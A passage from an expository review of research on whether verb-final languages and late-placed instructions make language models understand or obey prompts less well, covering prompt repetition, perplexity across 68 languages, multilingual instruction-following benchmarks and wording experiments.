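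Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, checked whether the second copy contains the missing information. They were studying embeddings, lists of numbers that represent whole texts so that a computer can compare them. One of their examples pairs "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" with "She loves summer for the warm evenings". When each sentence appears only once, the model represents *She loves summer* identically in both. The researchers generated sentences with identical beginnings and different endings, repeated each one in the input to the model Mistral-7B, and compared only the beginnings of the second copies. The representations of those beginnings were typically more similar when the endings had similar meanings, so information from the ending had reached the earlier words.

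This is the best direct evidence that early words have poorer representations on a first reading, and the sentence pairs closely resemble *şifreyi söyle* and *şifreyi söyleme*. Repetition improved scores on a standard set of embedding tasks by over 9% without further training, but by only about 0.7% after the researchers trained the model to produce embeddings. Kukić and colleagues also had to train their models to label individual words, such as names. After that training, repetition beat removing the mask in all seven models, on average across four datasets.

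In the central study on ordinary prompts, *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Google researchers Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, by pasting in the whole prompt twice. Without step-by-step reasoning, repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly worsened them in none. The threshold for significance was loose (p < 0.1), but chance alone would have produced about as many losses as wins.

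The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question, as the causal account predicts. They were largest on a task that the researchers designed to show the effect, in which the prompt listed 50 names and then asked for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 21.33% right with one copy of the prompt and 97.33% with two. This prompt resembles a verb-final command in that the model encodes the entire list before it reaches the question. However, counting to the 25th name is much harder than linking one password to one verb.

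### Rereading or extra computation?

A second copy of the prompt also gives the model more tokens to process, so it does more computation before it answers. Leviathan and colleagues controlled for this by padding the prompt with full stops to the same length, and found no improvement.

In newer models, however, extra tokens can help even when they don't repeat the problem. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models competition mathematics problems and made them answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt contained five copies of the problem, and it rose by the same amount with a single copy followed by the numbers from 1 to 300. Counting adds nothing to the representation of the problem, so at least some models can use the extra tokens to compute more.

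Extra tokens alone don't explain every gain from repetition. On arithmetic problems, ten copies of the problem raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53.2% to 68.3%, while filler, in the form of counting to 100, cut it to 31.8%. Repetition also tended to help weaker models more than filler did. Still, an improvement from repetition doesn't by itself prove that the early words had poor representations, so a study of late verbs would also need a filler condition.

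### Where repetition stops helping

An independent test found no benefit from repetition. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) compared prompting methods on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, using Llama, Mistral and Granite models for the tests without reasoning. Repetition lowered average accuracy by 1.15 points. They report p = 0.017 for this difference in their table but call it non-significant in the text. The Google study used none of these models, which may explain some of the disagreement.

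In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that repeating the prompt raised the average score of a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, from 66.9% to 68.5% over seven tests. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, repetition hurt two of their three models. On long prompts, it helped Qwen by 1.5 points at 4,000 tokens and 2.3 at 8,000, but not at all at 16,000. Repeating only the roughly 15% of tokens that were hardest for the model to predict kept most of the average gain. If that carries over to instructions, a developer could repeat just an unexpected negation and its verb.

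The benefit mostly disappears when a model reasons in writing before it answers. *Replay Before You Reply* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two conditions in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, on five text tests.

| Study | Effect of repetition without reasoning | Effect of repetition with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Leviathan and colleagues | better in 47 of 70 tests, worse in 0 | better in 5 of 28 tests, worse in 1 |
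| Zhang and colleagues | +3.1 points | +0.7 points |
| Preet and colleagues | −1.15 points | −0.39 points (not significant) |

The likely reason is that reasoning models repeat the prompt themselves. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured what share of the three-token sequences in models' reasoning also occurred in the prompt. For prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the share ranged from 20.0% for a Claude model to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. When a model restates a Japanese prohibition in its reasoning, it encodes *pasuwādo* ("password") again, this time with the complete prohibition already in its context. Any handicap from a late verb should therefore be largest when a model answers immediately and small when it reasons first.

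Most of these studies measure whether models answer questions correctly, not whether they obey instructions. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2024) comes closer because it repeated an instruction about how to reply. The prompt asked whether the writer of a social media post was depressed and told the model to answer only "Yes" or "No". Restating that requirement at the end typically improved results by 1 to 2%, and by more than 10% for some Mistral-based models, but Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse. The added line also put the instruction right before the reply, so the shorter distance could explain the gain just as well as re-encoding. By contrast, *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question in reading tests neither helped nor hurt.

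### Which part needs the other?

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, give the clearest demonstration that the mask itself can cause errors. They tested 21 models on reading questions with a passage, a question and four answer options. The models averaged 69.26% with the passage first but 54.54% with it last, which is about what they scored with no passage.

The accuracy gap between passage-first and options-first prompts shrank to 0.02 points in models whose attention runs in both directions. When the passage came first, blocking attention from the options to the passage cut accuracy from 69.26% to 42.46%. When the options came first, repeating them after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points. So when the options come first, the model encodes them without the evidence and can't fully make up for this when it answers, even though the whole prompt is then available. This weakens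 the argument that a model is safe because it reads everything before replying.

But these results don't favour early verbs. In the better order, the passage comes before the question, so the model encodes the passage without access to the question. Ok and Lee also found that, in tests without answer options, models did better when the evidence came before the question. Encoding the options before the passage they had to be checked against made the models perform worse.

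The better word order for a command therefore depends on whether the model relies more on its representation of the verb or of the noun. If it relies more on the verb, Japanese has the advantage, because *akasanaide* comes after the password and its representation can include what must stay secret. If it relies more on the noun, English has the advantage, because the password comes after the verb and its representation can include the prohibition, which the model can then retrieve when the password is mentioned later. The weak-encoding prediction is right that the model encodes early words with less information, but that doesn't mean the model obeys less often.

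### A dozen words or a thousand

Reordering a clause moves a verb by perhaps 5 to 20 tokens, while experiments on prompt position typically move an instruction or passage by hundreds or thousands of tokens.

In "Do not tell anyone outside the company the password that the administrator gave out yesterday", 12 words follow the verb "tell". In a verb-final version, none do. If this sentence is in a system message and ends 2,000 tokens before the reply, and each word is one token, the verb is 2,012 tokens from the reply in English and 2,000 in the verb-final version, a difference of 0.6%. Even if distance matters, the effect of such a small shift should be hard to detect. It would be easier to detect in a short prompt that ends with the command, where the verb might be 12 tokens from the end or right next to it.

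The results for moving whole passages can't simply be scaled down to a verb, either. In Ok and Lee's tests, putting the passage last lowered scores by 6.2 and 7.3 points in the two datasets with passages of about 70 words, by 24.8 points at about 195 words, and by 20.8 at about 305. The drop was smaller for short passages, but the datasets also differ in difficulty, and even the shortest passages are several times as long as the distance a verb shifts in a typical clause.

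Short distances may sometimes matter. With the passage last, the loss was 19.2 points when the correct answer was option C and 9.9 when it was option D. Ok and Lee attribute this to D being one option closer to the passage. A preference for particular letters could produce the same pattern, since models that can't use the passage have to guess.

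## Do models perform worse in verb-final languages?

On average, models trained on plenty of text predict SOV languages less well than SVO languages, and many also follow instructions less well in SOV languages. It is far less certain that the late verb is the reason, because the two groups of languages differ in many other ways.

### Predicting text in 68 languages

The most thorough comparison is by Arzt and colleagues, who used Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on a single language. For each of 68 languages, they compared four models, trained on 5 MB, 10 MB, 100 MB and 1 GB of text. Goldfish's developers adjusted these amounts because some scripts take up more storage than others. The 5 MB Burmese model, for example, was trained on 25 MB.

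The usual measure, average surprisal per token, doesn't work across languages, because a token may be a whole word in one language and a single syllable in another. Arzt and colleagues therefore gave every model the same content, a set of English sentences that people had translated into each language, and calculated:

bits per English character = total surprisal of the translated sentences / number of characters in the English originals

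Suppose an English sentence has 100 characters, and the Turkish model's total surprisal for the Turkish translation is 145 bits. The score is then 1.45. A lower score means the model predicted the text better. The table gives the median for each group.

| Training text | SVO (32 languages) | SOV (22 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 MB | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 10 MB | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| 100 MB | 1.55 | 1.64 |
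| 1 GB | 1.32 | 1.45 |

At 5 MB, the two groups tie. At 1 GB, the typical SOV language takes about 10% more bits than the typical SVO language, and the SVO language has the better score in 88% of all possible SOV-SVO pairs.

Two smaller groups weaken the case that late verbs cause the worse performance. Arabic, Tagalog and Welsh usually put the verb first, yet their median at 1 GB was 1.42, almost as bad as that of the SOV languages. Eleven languages without a dominant order scored 1.33, almost the same as the SVO languages, even though the group includes German and Dutch, which put many verbs last.

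Multilingual models mostly show the same gap. The largest version of mGPT scored 1.44 on SVO languages and 1.68 on SOV ones, and the larger of two XGLM models scored 1.41 and 1.78. BLOOM is the exception. Its largest tested version scored 2.81 on SVO languages and 1.82 on SOV ones. But 21 of its 28 SVO languages belong to the Niger-Congo family of Africa, which includes Yoruba and Zulu. These 21 had a median of only 1.7 MB of training text, against 3.7 GB for BLOOM's other languages, and SVO order clearly didn't make up for the shortage.

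### What the controls leave unexplained

Arzt and colleagues then checked whether other differences between the languages could account for the gap. They fitted a regression to the Goldfish scores for 50 languages, 32 SVO and 18 SOV:

score = a + b × SOV + c × size + d × SOV × size + controls + language

Here, SOV is 1 for an SOV language and 0 for an SVO one, and size is the logarithm of the amount of text. The last term lets each language be easier or harder than average at every size. The coefficient b is the SOV penalty at about 47 MB, the middle of the range, and d is how much the penalty grows each time the text increases about eightfold. The controls are the variety of word forms in the language, its resource level, and the share of its training text that came from a web crawl rather than more carefully selected sources.

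Without the controls, b is 0.071 bits and d is 0.049. With all three, b falls to 0.030, which is too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.22), but d falls only to 0.038 (p = 0.001). The coefficients with controls imply that an SOV language would be roughly level at 5 MB with an SVO language that had the same values on the controls, and about 0.09 bits behind at 1 GB. Without the controls, it would be about 0.14 bits behind at 1 GB, so the controls explain roughly two fifths of that gap.

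Script doesn't explain all of it either. When Arzt and colleagues compared only languages with alphabets, the gap still grew from near zero to 0.057 bits. That comparison includes only seven SOV languages, so the estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.131).

Arzt and colleagues nevertheless attribute the SVO advantage to the data rather than the word order. Languages with more resources tend to have cleaner and more varied text, which a count of megabytes doesn't capture, and this difference could matter more as the amount of text grows. There is a hint of this among the SVO languages, where Indonesian scored best at 5 and 10 MB, narrowly ahead of English, but English led at the larger sizes. Word order can't explain this change, since both languages are SVO.

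This is plausible, but the regression doesn't establish it. The same growing gap would appear if a model needed a lot of text before it could benefit from an easier word order. The larger Goldfish models also have more parameters as well as more text, so model size could explain part of the growth. The results show that SOV languages fall behind for reasons the measured controls don't fully capture, and the late verb may or may not be one of them.

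### 192 invented languages

Arzt and colleagues also support their argument with artificial languages, where they could change the word order and nothing else. They combined the six basic orders with five other choices that they also use to classify real languages, such as the position of the adjective. Each choice has two options, which gives 6 × 2⁵ = 192 languages. Every language has the same sentences, with the same made-up words in a different order. The researchers trained small transformers on each language and compared their perplexity, a measure of uncertainty based on surprisal. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

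Perplexity was generally lower in head-final languages. The largest difference came from placing relative clauses before the noun, as in Japanese, which reduced perplexity by 4 to 7 points. The order of subject, object and verb had a less consistent effect. With 5 MB of text, SOV was the easiest of the six orders on average, but with 10 MB, the three orders with the verb before the subject were easiest and SVO was the hardest.

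*Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages* (White and Cotterell, 2021) had already found a similar pattern with 64 artificial grammars. Transformers did better with head-final order on each of six word-order choices, and about equally well on SOV and the very rare OVS. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary, performed nearly the same on every grammar.

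Transformers evidently have no general difficulty with late verbs. However, the artificial sentences have no meaning, and any noun can go with any verb of the right type, so they lack the clues that Levy's theory says make a late verb easier to read. Arzt and colleagues found that verbs were the hardest of the three elements to predict in the artificial languages but the easiest in real ones.

The missing clues also weaken Arzt and colleagues' argument that the SVO advantage must come from the data. Their evidence is that the same architecture does better on opposite orders in artificial and real languages, which clearly shows that it doesn't favour SVO everywhere. But "data" here includes meaning as well as quantity and quality, and word order might affect how well a model can use meaning.

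### Reordering real sentences

Some researchers have changed the word order of real text while keeping its meaning. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen (2019), in *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages*, made versions of English such as *the man the apples eats*. They removed the verb and trained LSTMs to predict whether its subject was singular or plural. Accuracy was 95.4% in SVO English and 90.6% in SOV English.

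Accuracy was probably low in SOV English because another noun often came between the subject and the verb. A noun that differed in number from the subject, such as the plural *apples* after the singular *man*, stood between the subject and the verb's position in 78% of SOV sentences, compared with 13% of SVO sentences. Accuracy was just as low in VOS English (89.5%), where the verb comes first but the object still separates it from the subject. It was high in VSO (95.1%) and OVS (95.7%). The LSTMs seem to have confused the subject with a nearer noun, much as one would expect from the memory theories of human reading. This problem shouldn't affect most commands, because commands like *reveal the password* have no expressed subject.

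Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, tested the idea in both English and Japanese. They took 100 million words of Wikipedia in each language and made versions that each reversed one word-order pattern. In one pair of versions, the English verb came after its object and the Japanese verb came before it. Four other pairs changed the position of auxiliaries, possessors, words like *is*, and prepositions or postpositions. They trained two kinds of transformer on each of the ten versions.

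By the end of training, English with late verbs was the only altered version with a significantly higher perplexity than its original (p = 0.03). But late verbs don't seem to be a problem in themselves, because moving the Japanese verb forward didn't make the language easier. Models trained on ordinary Japanese were better at choosing between the correct and the swapped order of a sentence than models trained on the altered version. Over the whole course of training, models trained on the original language did better in all ten comparisons. The models apparently learn more easily when a language puts its heads consistently first or consistently last.

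Errors in the altered text may also have contributed, since they could raise perplexity by themselves. Xu and colleagues used automatic grammatical analysis to decide what to swap. A native speaker who checked a sample of the late-verb English found that only about 74% of the swaps were correct.

A third approach is to reverse whole sentences. In *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) used speeches from the European Parliament in ten languages, none of them verb-final. They reordered the words to varying degrees, from the original order through complete disorder to full reversal, using the same reordering for sentences of the same length. They then trained a transformer from scratch on each version.

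Disorder made every language harder to predict, but reversal had little effect. The typical difference between a reordering and its mirror image was only about 6% of the increase that disorder caused, and it slightly favoured the reversed text. Reversal turns *do not reveal the password* into *password the reveal not do*, which has a late verb, a late negation and a head-final structure throughout. (A full SVO sentence becomes OVS, so this isn't a direct test of SOV.)

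Mathematically, a perfect predictor would find both directions equally easy. For two words, the probability of the sentence is the same whichever word comes first:

P(open) × P(door | open) = P(door) × P(open | door)

The logarithms therefore add up to the same total surprisal in both directions. A real model's totals can differ between directions only because it learns some patterns less well than others. As expected, total surprisal depends only weakly on direction. But a model could become worse at linking a particular verb to its object without changing the sentence's total surprisal, so this measure may miss the kind of failure that matters for instructions.

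Vocabulary accounted for most of the differences between the ten languages. Mayer Martins and colleagues predicted each language's surprisal at every degree of reordering from figures such as average word length and the share of the text made up by the 100 most frequent words. They left that language out when fitting the model, and the predictions explained 97% of the variance overall. The result needs repeating with more than ten languages, especially ones such as Turkish, but it suggests that having many rare word forms can make a language harder to predict, whatever its word order.

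### Writing in a head-final language

Word order may affect how well a model writes even if it doesn't affect how well the model predicts text, and translation tests writing. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, gave models the rules and vocabulary of two invented languages and asked them to translate a sentence from one into the other. The source language was always SVO. The target language's word order (SVO, SOV or OVS) made practically no difference to GPT-5's performance, even as the grammars and sentences got longer.

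The prompt included the word-order rules, so GPT-5 had to follow a written instruction to put the verb last, which it could do reliably. Other features did affect its accuracy. It did worst when it had to add verb endings for person and number that the source language lacked. Its accuracy was also lower in Cyrillic script than in Latin, and lower still in Hebrew. Researchers testing real Turkish, with its verb endings, or real Hindi, with its own script, could easily mistake these effects for an effect of word order.

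Results from real languages are less reassuring. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza, 2026) tested two models on translation from seven languages into 52 others. It scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its character sequences matched those of a human translation. Scores were lower for languages with more head-final phrases, even after controlling for the amount of text on the web, script, relatedness to the source language and variety of word forms. An increase of one standard deviation in head-final phrases was associated with a drop of about 2.6 points for NLLB-200 and 3.1 for Tower+, which is closer in design to a chat assistant.

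This is the strongest evidence here against a purely data-based explanation, but it has limits. Hirak and colleagues had to estimate how much of each language the models had seen from its presence on the web, and they call that estimate very rough. The regression also treats the 364 language pairs as independent, although each target language appears seven times with the same word order, so it probably overstates the statistical significance. Official support for a language made a much larger difference to Tower+, at 15 points.

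Translation systems often keep several possible beginnings of a translation instead of committing to one. When Hirak and colleagues increased the number of beginnings kept from one to seven, both models produced translations that they assigned a higher probability, and the increase was greater for head-final languages. Choosing one word at a time may therefore be a worse strategy when the head comes late. For NLLB-200, though, the gain in translation quality did not reliably depend on whether the language was head-final.

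### Following instructions in 30 languages

None of these results shows whether a model obeys a Japanese command less often than an English one. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested instruction following in 30 languages, using prompts adapted from 541 English ones. A program can check the prompts' requirements, such as using a word at least ten times, adding a postscript or putting the whole answer in quotation marks.

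Arzt and colleagues label 17 of the 30 languages as SVO and seven as SOV: Bengali, Japanese, Kazakh, Korean, Nepali, Turkish and Urdu. The table gives the median score for each group, with the range in brackets. Chinese is missing from the figures for Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o.

| Model | SVO | SOV |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 63.2 (29.2–76.2) | 56.3 (44.8–62.3) |
| Mistral-Large | 75.4 (17.8–82.3) | 68.7 (49.2–76.5) |
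| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.3 (37.5–90.5) | 73.7 (62.5–79.0) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.5 (51.4–84.9) | 77.6 (70.0–80.0) |
| GPT-4o | 79.7 (59.1–87.8) | 79.3 (74.8–79.8) |

Across all models, the SOV languages are about 7 points behind, but the gap nearly disappears in GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. These models are also transformers, so if late verbs were a basic difficulty for causal attention, we would expect at least some of the gap to remain. A larger or better-trained model might learn to overcome the difficulty, but the data would fit equally well if these models had learned more from the available text in each language.

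Scores vary much more within each group than between the groups. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.9 in English and 51.4 in Yoruba, which are both SVO. It scored 80.0 in Japanese, which is verb-final. That was higher than its scores in Romanian (76.2), Ukrainian (75.3) and nine other languages that are SVO or have no dominant order.

The gap between Polish and Czech suggests how noisy these scores are. The two are closely related SVO languages with the Latin alphabet and similar resources, but GPT-4o-mini scored 69.5 in Polish and 77.0 in Czech. Most other models also did worse in Polish, so the Polish version of the test is a likely cause. A gap of a few points between Japanese and English could easily have a similar cause.

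### Comparing languages with similar resources

*MAXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) allows a somewhat fairer comparison because it sorts its 23 languages into three resource levels. Each language has 795 prompts with one to three instructions, such as keeping a reply between 50 and 80 words. A program checked some kinds of instruction, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the others. The table shows the average score of five models in the SVO and SOV languages.

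| Resource level | SVO | SOV |
|---|---|---|
| High | Swedish 81.4, Portuguese 80.0, English 79.7, French 78.9, Chinese 77.0 | Japanese 76.4 |
| Medium | Romanian 79.9, Indonesian 77.8, Malay 77.3 | Turkish 73.6, Korean 72.9, Bengali 68.3, Hindi 68.2 |
| Low | Zulu 61.4 | Kyrgyz 68.0, Tamil 62.3, Telugu 61.8, Quechua 46.5 |

At the medium level, all four SOV languages scored lower than all three SVO languages, by an average of 7.6 points. This is the clearest sign of an SOV disadvantage in either instruction-following test. But all three SVO languages use the Latin alphabet, while only one of the SOV languages, Turkish, does. At the high level, Japanese scored only 0.6 points lower than Chinese, the other language with a non-Latin script. At the low level, three of the four SOV languages scored higher than Zulu.

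The size of the gap also differs between the two benchmarks. Both include GPT-4o results for three SOV languages (Turkish, Korean and Bengali) and three SVO languages (Romanian, Indonesian and Malay). The SOV languages scored on average 5.3 points lower than the SVO languages on Liu and colleagues' test, but only 1.2 points lower on Zeng and colleagues' test. The languages have the same word order in both tests, so most of this difference probably comes from the tasks, the translations or the scoring.

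Liu and colleagues also gave models instructions in English and asked for replies in another language, which roughly separates understanding the instruction from writing the answer. They report detailed results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model than GPT-4o.

| Resource level | Instructions in the language of the reply | Instructions in English |
|---|---|---|
| High | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| Medium | 58.7 | 67.0 |
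| Low | 31.5 | 52.7 |

In the medium- and low-resource groups, much of the problem was evidently understanding the instruction. English instructions put the verb early, but they are also in the language the model knows best. The low-resource group includes Zulu, Armenian and Georgian as well as SOV languages, and the improvement with English instructions closely follows resource level. Word order could account for part of the improvement, but the averages are not enough to determine whether it does.

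Both benchmarks tested models from 2024 or earlier, and current models may well have smaller gaps. The tests also mostly cover requirements for the form or content of a reply, with no conflict between a system message and a user. A model could write the requested number of bullet points in every language and still keep a password secret more reliably in some languages than in others.

### What else differs between the groups

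At least seven other differences between SOV and SVO languages could lower a model's scores.

The most obvious confound is resource level, or how much data is available in a language. The SVO languages in Arzt and colleagues' sample average 3.35 on a resource scale from 0 to 5, while the SOV languages average 2.24. Of the 19 SVO or SOV languages in the top two resource classes, 14 are SVO. More text gives a model more examples of all kinds of language use, including how people phrase commands.

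Data quality also differs between languages. Web text in less common languages contains more errors and more material in the wrong language, and often covers a narrower range of topics. Goldfish equalised the amount of content but not its quality. Post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, probably adds another imbalance because its examples are often mainly in English.

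SOV and SVO languages also tend to use different scripts. In the collection of translated sentences that Arzt and colleagues used, 71% of SOV languages have a non-alphabetic script, compared with 19% of SVO languages. Script can affect instruction-following scores in ways that have little to do with understanding a command. For instance, Liu and colleagues found that instructions about punctuation were especially difficult in Telugu, and Zeng and colleagues had to change instructions about capital letters for languages that have none.

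Script also affects how a tokeniser splits text into tokens. A tokeniser built mainly around English may keep *reveal* whole but break its Hindi equivalent into several pieces. The model then has to combine these pieces before it can use the word, and it has a longer prompt to process. In Turkish, tokenisation may also determine whether the negative *-me* is a separate token. Hirak and colleagues found that the average number of tokens per word did not affect translation scores once they had controlled for the other differences, but they didn't examine individual words such as negations.

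Morphology, the way a language builds its words, causes a related problem. Turkish expresses person, tense and negation with suffixes on the verb, so each verb has many forms and most of them are rare. In Arzt and colleagues' regression, languages with more varied word forms were harder to predict. This effect shrank as the amount of text grew, so it can't explain why SOV languages fell further behind.

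Translation quality is another factor, because benchmark writers usually start from English and an awkward translation can make an instruction harder to follow in any word order. Zeng and colleagues compared raw machine translations with versions that people had corrected and adapted to the local culture. In Yoruba, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7.1 points lower on the raw translations than on the corrected versions, a difference about as large as the average gap between SVO and SOV languages on the same benchmark.

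The last difference is language family. Related languages share vocabulary and grammar, so what a model learns from English can help it with Swedish or Portuguese. Of the 32 SVO languages in the Goldfish comparison, 22 are Indo-European languages of Europe. Half of the 22 SOV languages come from two South Asian groups, Indo-Aryan (such as Hindi and Bengali) and Dravidian (such as Tamil and Telugu). Treating each language as independent evidence about word order therefore overstates the amount of evidence.

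These differences usually occur together, so they are hard to separate statistically. Kazakh, for instance, is an SOV language with fewer resources than English, a Cyrillic script and many suffixes. Hungarian and Turkish are a better match than most pairs. Both use the Latin alphabet, build long words from suffixes, fall outside the Indo-European family and belong to the same resource class, but only Turkish is normally verb-final. On Zeng and colleagues' test, GPT-4o scored 78.6 in Hungarian and 79.2 in Turkish.

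## Does it matter where in a prompt or sentence an instruction stands?

Comparing languages changes the script, the training data and the translation along with the word order. Moving an instruction within one language avoids most of these problems, and researchers have tried this both within a sentence and across a whole prompt. Position can make a large difference in both cases, but the effect varies a lot between models, and something else usually changes along with the position.

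### A late number in an English sentence

The nearest thing to a test of clause position comes from Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They gave models 100 short factual requests, each with a rule that the answer must have exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They then phrased the rule in different ways while keeping the request and the number the same. Each model answered each prompt three times, and a program counted the words in the replies. The test suite, called WISE, covers up to thirteen models from seven companies. Nine of them took part in this comparison:

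| Wording | Place of the number | Place of the main verb | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Answer using exactly eight words* | 4th of 5 words | 1st | 54.9% |
| *Your answer should consist of a total of exactly eight words* | 10th of 11 | 4th | 48.2% |
| *The total number of words in your answer should be exactly eight* | 12th of 12 | 10th | 36.7% |

Compliance was 18.2 points lower with the last wording than with the first (95% confidence interval 15.1 to 21.3). The first wording is a command and the last is a statement, which could explain some of the drop. But compliance was only 6.7 points lower with the second wording, which is also a statement and almost as long as the last, so something else must account for the remaining 11.5 points.

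The change varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 64.3% with the second wording to 35.7% with the third, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 63.0% to 60.0% and GPT-5.5 rose slightly, from 55.0% to 56.7%. Without Opus, the average loss would be 9.4 points. If causal attention alone made the late number hard to use, the scores of Sonnet and GPT-5.5 should have fallen sharply too, unless those models have learned to compensate.

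This experiment is useful because it moves the decisive information later while keeping the task and the scoring the same. A late word should also hurt performance most in this setup, because the program counted everything in the reply, so the models could not reason in writing first.

This comparison doesn't properly test late verbs. The number moves by only two words between the second wording and the third. The main verb moves by six, but it changes from *consist* to *be*, and neither verb carries much of the instruction. The third wording also separates *eight* from *words*, which normally stand together. Zhan and colleagues tried only one sentence of each kind, all in English. Turkish readers expect the verb at the end of its clause, and it usually appears there in Turkish training data, whereas English speakers would rarely put the number last in a request like this.

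Distance from the reply doesn't explain the result either. Ending the sentence with *eight* puts the number slightly closer to the reply, which should have helped if distance had any effect.

### Eleven ways to ask for eight words

The same study tested nine negative wordings, mostly to see whether words such as *not* and *avoid* reduce compliance. Compliance follows a clear pattern when all the wordings are sorted by how they mention the number. The table shows the change in compliance relative to *Answer using exactly eight words*, which had a compliance rate between 49.2% and 54.9%, depending on the set of models.

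| How the number appears | Wording | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "exactly eight words" | *Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words* | +0.7 |
| | *Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words* | −2.6 |
| | *Your answer should consist of a total of exactly eight words* | −6.7 |
| "eight words" | *Never use more or fewer than eight words* | −8.6 |
| | *Do not use more or fewer than eight words* | −10.4 |
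| | *Your answer should have no length other than eight words* | −12.2 |
| | *Avoid exceeding or falling short of eight words* | −15.2 |
| "eight" as the last word | *The total number of words in your answer should be exactly eight* | −18.2 |
| | *Avoid using any number of words other than eight* | −20.5 |
| | *Avoid an answer with a word count different from eight* | −23.9 |
| | *Use no word count except eight* | −30.5 |

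All four wordings that end in the number did worse than all the others. Their position could explain this, but so could the phrase *exactly eight words*, which appears in all the wordings that did best, including two with a double negative that most people would find clumsy. Models have presumably seen that phrase very often in training, and may respond to it almost regardless of the rest of the sentence. Testing a wording such as *Use exactly eight words in your answer*, which moves the whole phrase forward, would help separate the two explanations.

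The pattern also holds only on average. Opus 4.8 scored 83.0% with *Avoid using any number of words other than eight* and 35.7% with the affirmative statement. Both end in the number, so for that model at least, having the number last can't be the whole problem.

People nearly always understood these wordings, so unclear instructions don't explain the models' losses. Five annotators agreed in all 20 of their judgements that the *no length other than* wording required the exact number, yet the models scored 12.2 points lower with it. For *Use no word count except eight*, which had the worst results, the annotators agreed in 18 of 20.

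Zhan and colleagues also tested three other rules on six models. When a reply had to contain a given word exactly once, compliance was 77.4% with a positive wording, 55.3% with a direct negation and 44.3% with *avoid*. When a reply could be any length from 8 to 12 words, the gaps were much smaller, with compliance at 89.4%, 85.8% and 80.6% respectively. When a reply had to consist only of JSON data, the order reversed, with compliance at 13.1% for the positive wording, 16.1% for the direct negation and 20.6% for *avoid*. Most of that reversal came from GPT-4o mini, which went from 7.0% with the positive wording to 55.0% with *avoid*.

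These differences are a problem for anyone comparing languages, because a translator has to choose one wording of each instruction in each language. In English, that choice alone can shift compliance by 30 points, while the average gap between SVO and SOV languages in the 30-language test by Zeng, Lyu and colleagues was about 7 points. The wording can also change which model looks best. Opus 4.8 ranked first with the short command and fifth with *Use no word count except eight*.

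### Conditions and commands

Another experiment in English changes the position of the command itself. Coding agents are systems in which a language model writes and edits software largely by itself, and developers usually give them standing rules in a text file. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule as the last line of that file in 86 programming tasks. The rule required the agent to put a short comment in every function (a named block of code) it added or changed. A session counted as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

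One version of the rule began with the command, *Add the comment*. Another began *If you add or modify a Python function*, so the command started at the ninth word. Claude Opus 5 complied in 78.0% of sessions with the direct version and 64.2% with the conditional one. Claude Sonnet 5's compliance fell from 71.6% to 35.6%. Two open-weight models also complied less often with the conditional version, but they rarely followed the rule in either form.

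Tsuchida and colleagues blame the condition, because the agent has to notice that its own action meets it. That is plausible, although the direct version also limits the rule, at its end, to functions that the agent adds or modifies. The wording could also matter, since the direct version mentions *every Python function* and the conditional one only *a Python function*, while the scoring required the comment in every function. Putting the same if-clause after the command would test the order by itself. The result would be useful for writing prompts in Japanese and Turkish, where an if-clause normally comes first.

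An early keyword is no guarantee of success. A third version opened with *Never*, and Sonnet 5 followed it in only 17.3% of sessions.

Whether an instruction is a command or a statement can also matter, and the effect may differ between languages. Mason (2026), in *Imperative Interference*, translated the system prompt of the coding tool Claude Code from English into Mandarin, French and Spanish, and tested four models with user messages in English. One instruction was not to use certain tools while saving changes to the code. Claude Haiku 4.5 always obeyed it in English and never in Mandarin, while Gemini Flash 2.0 always obeyed it in Mandarin and never in English.

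Mason then rewrote this instruction as a list of what was disabled and what was required. The variance between languages fell by 81% on average across the four models (p = 0.045), and Haiku followed the new version in Mandarin every time. The study is small, with three attempts at each test, and the rewrite changed the layout as well as the grammar. But all four languages are SVO, so the original differences can't come from the basic order of verb and object. If a test compares an English command with a Japanese polite request or an impersonal German instruction, a similar effect could easily be mistaken for an effect of word order.

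### The order of several rules

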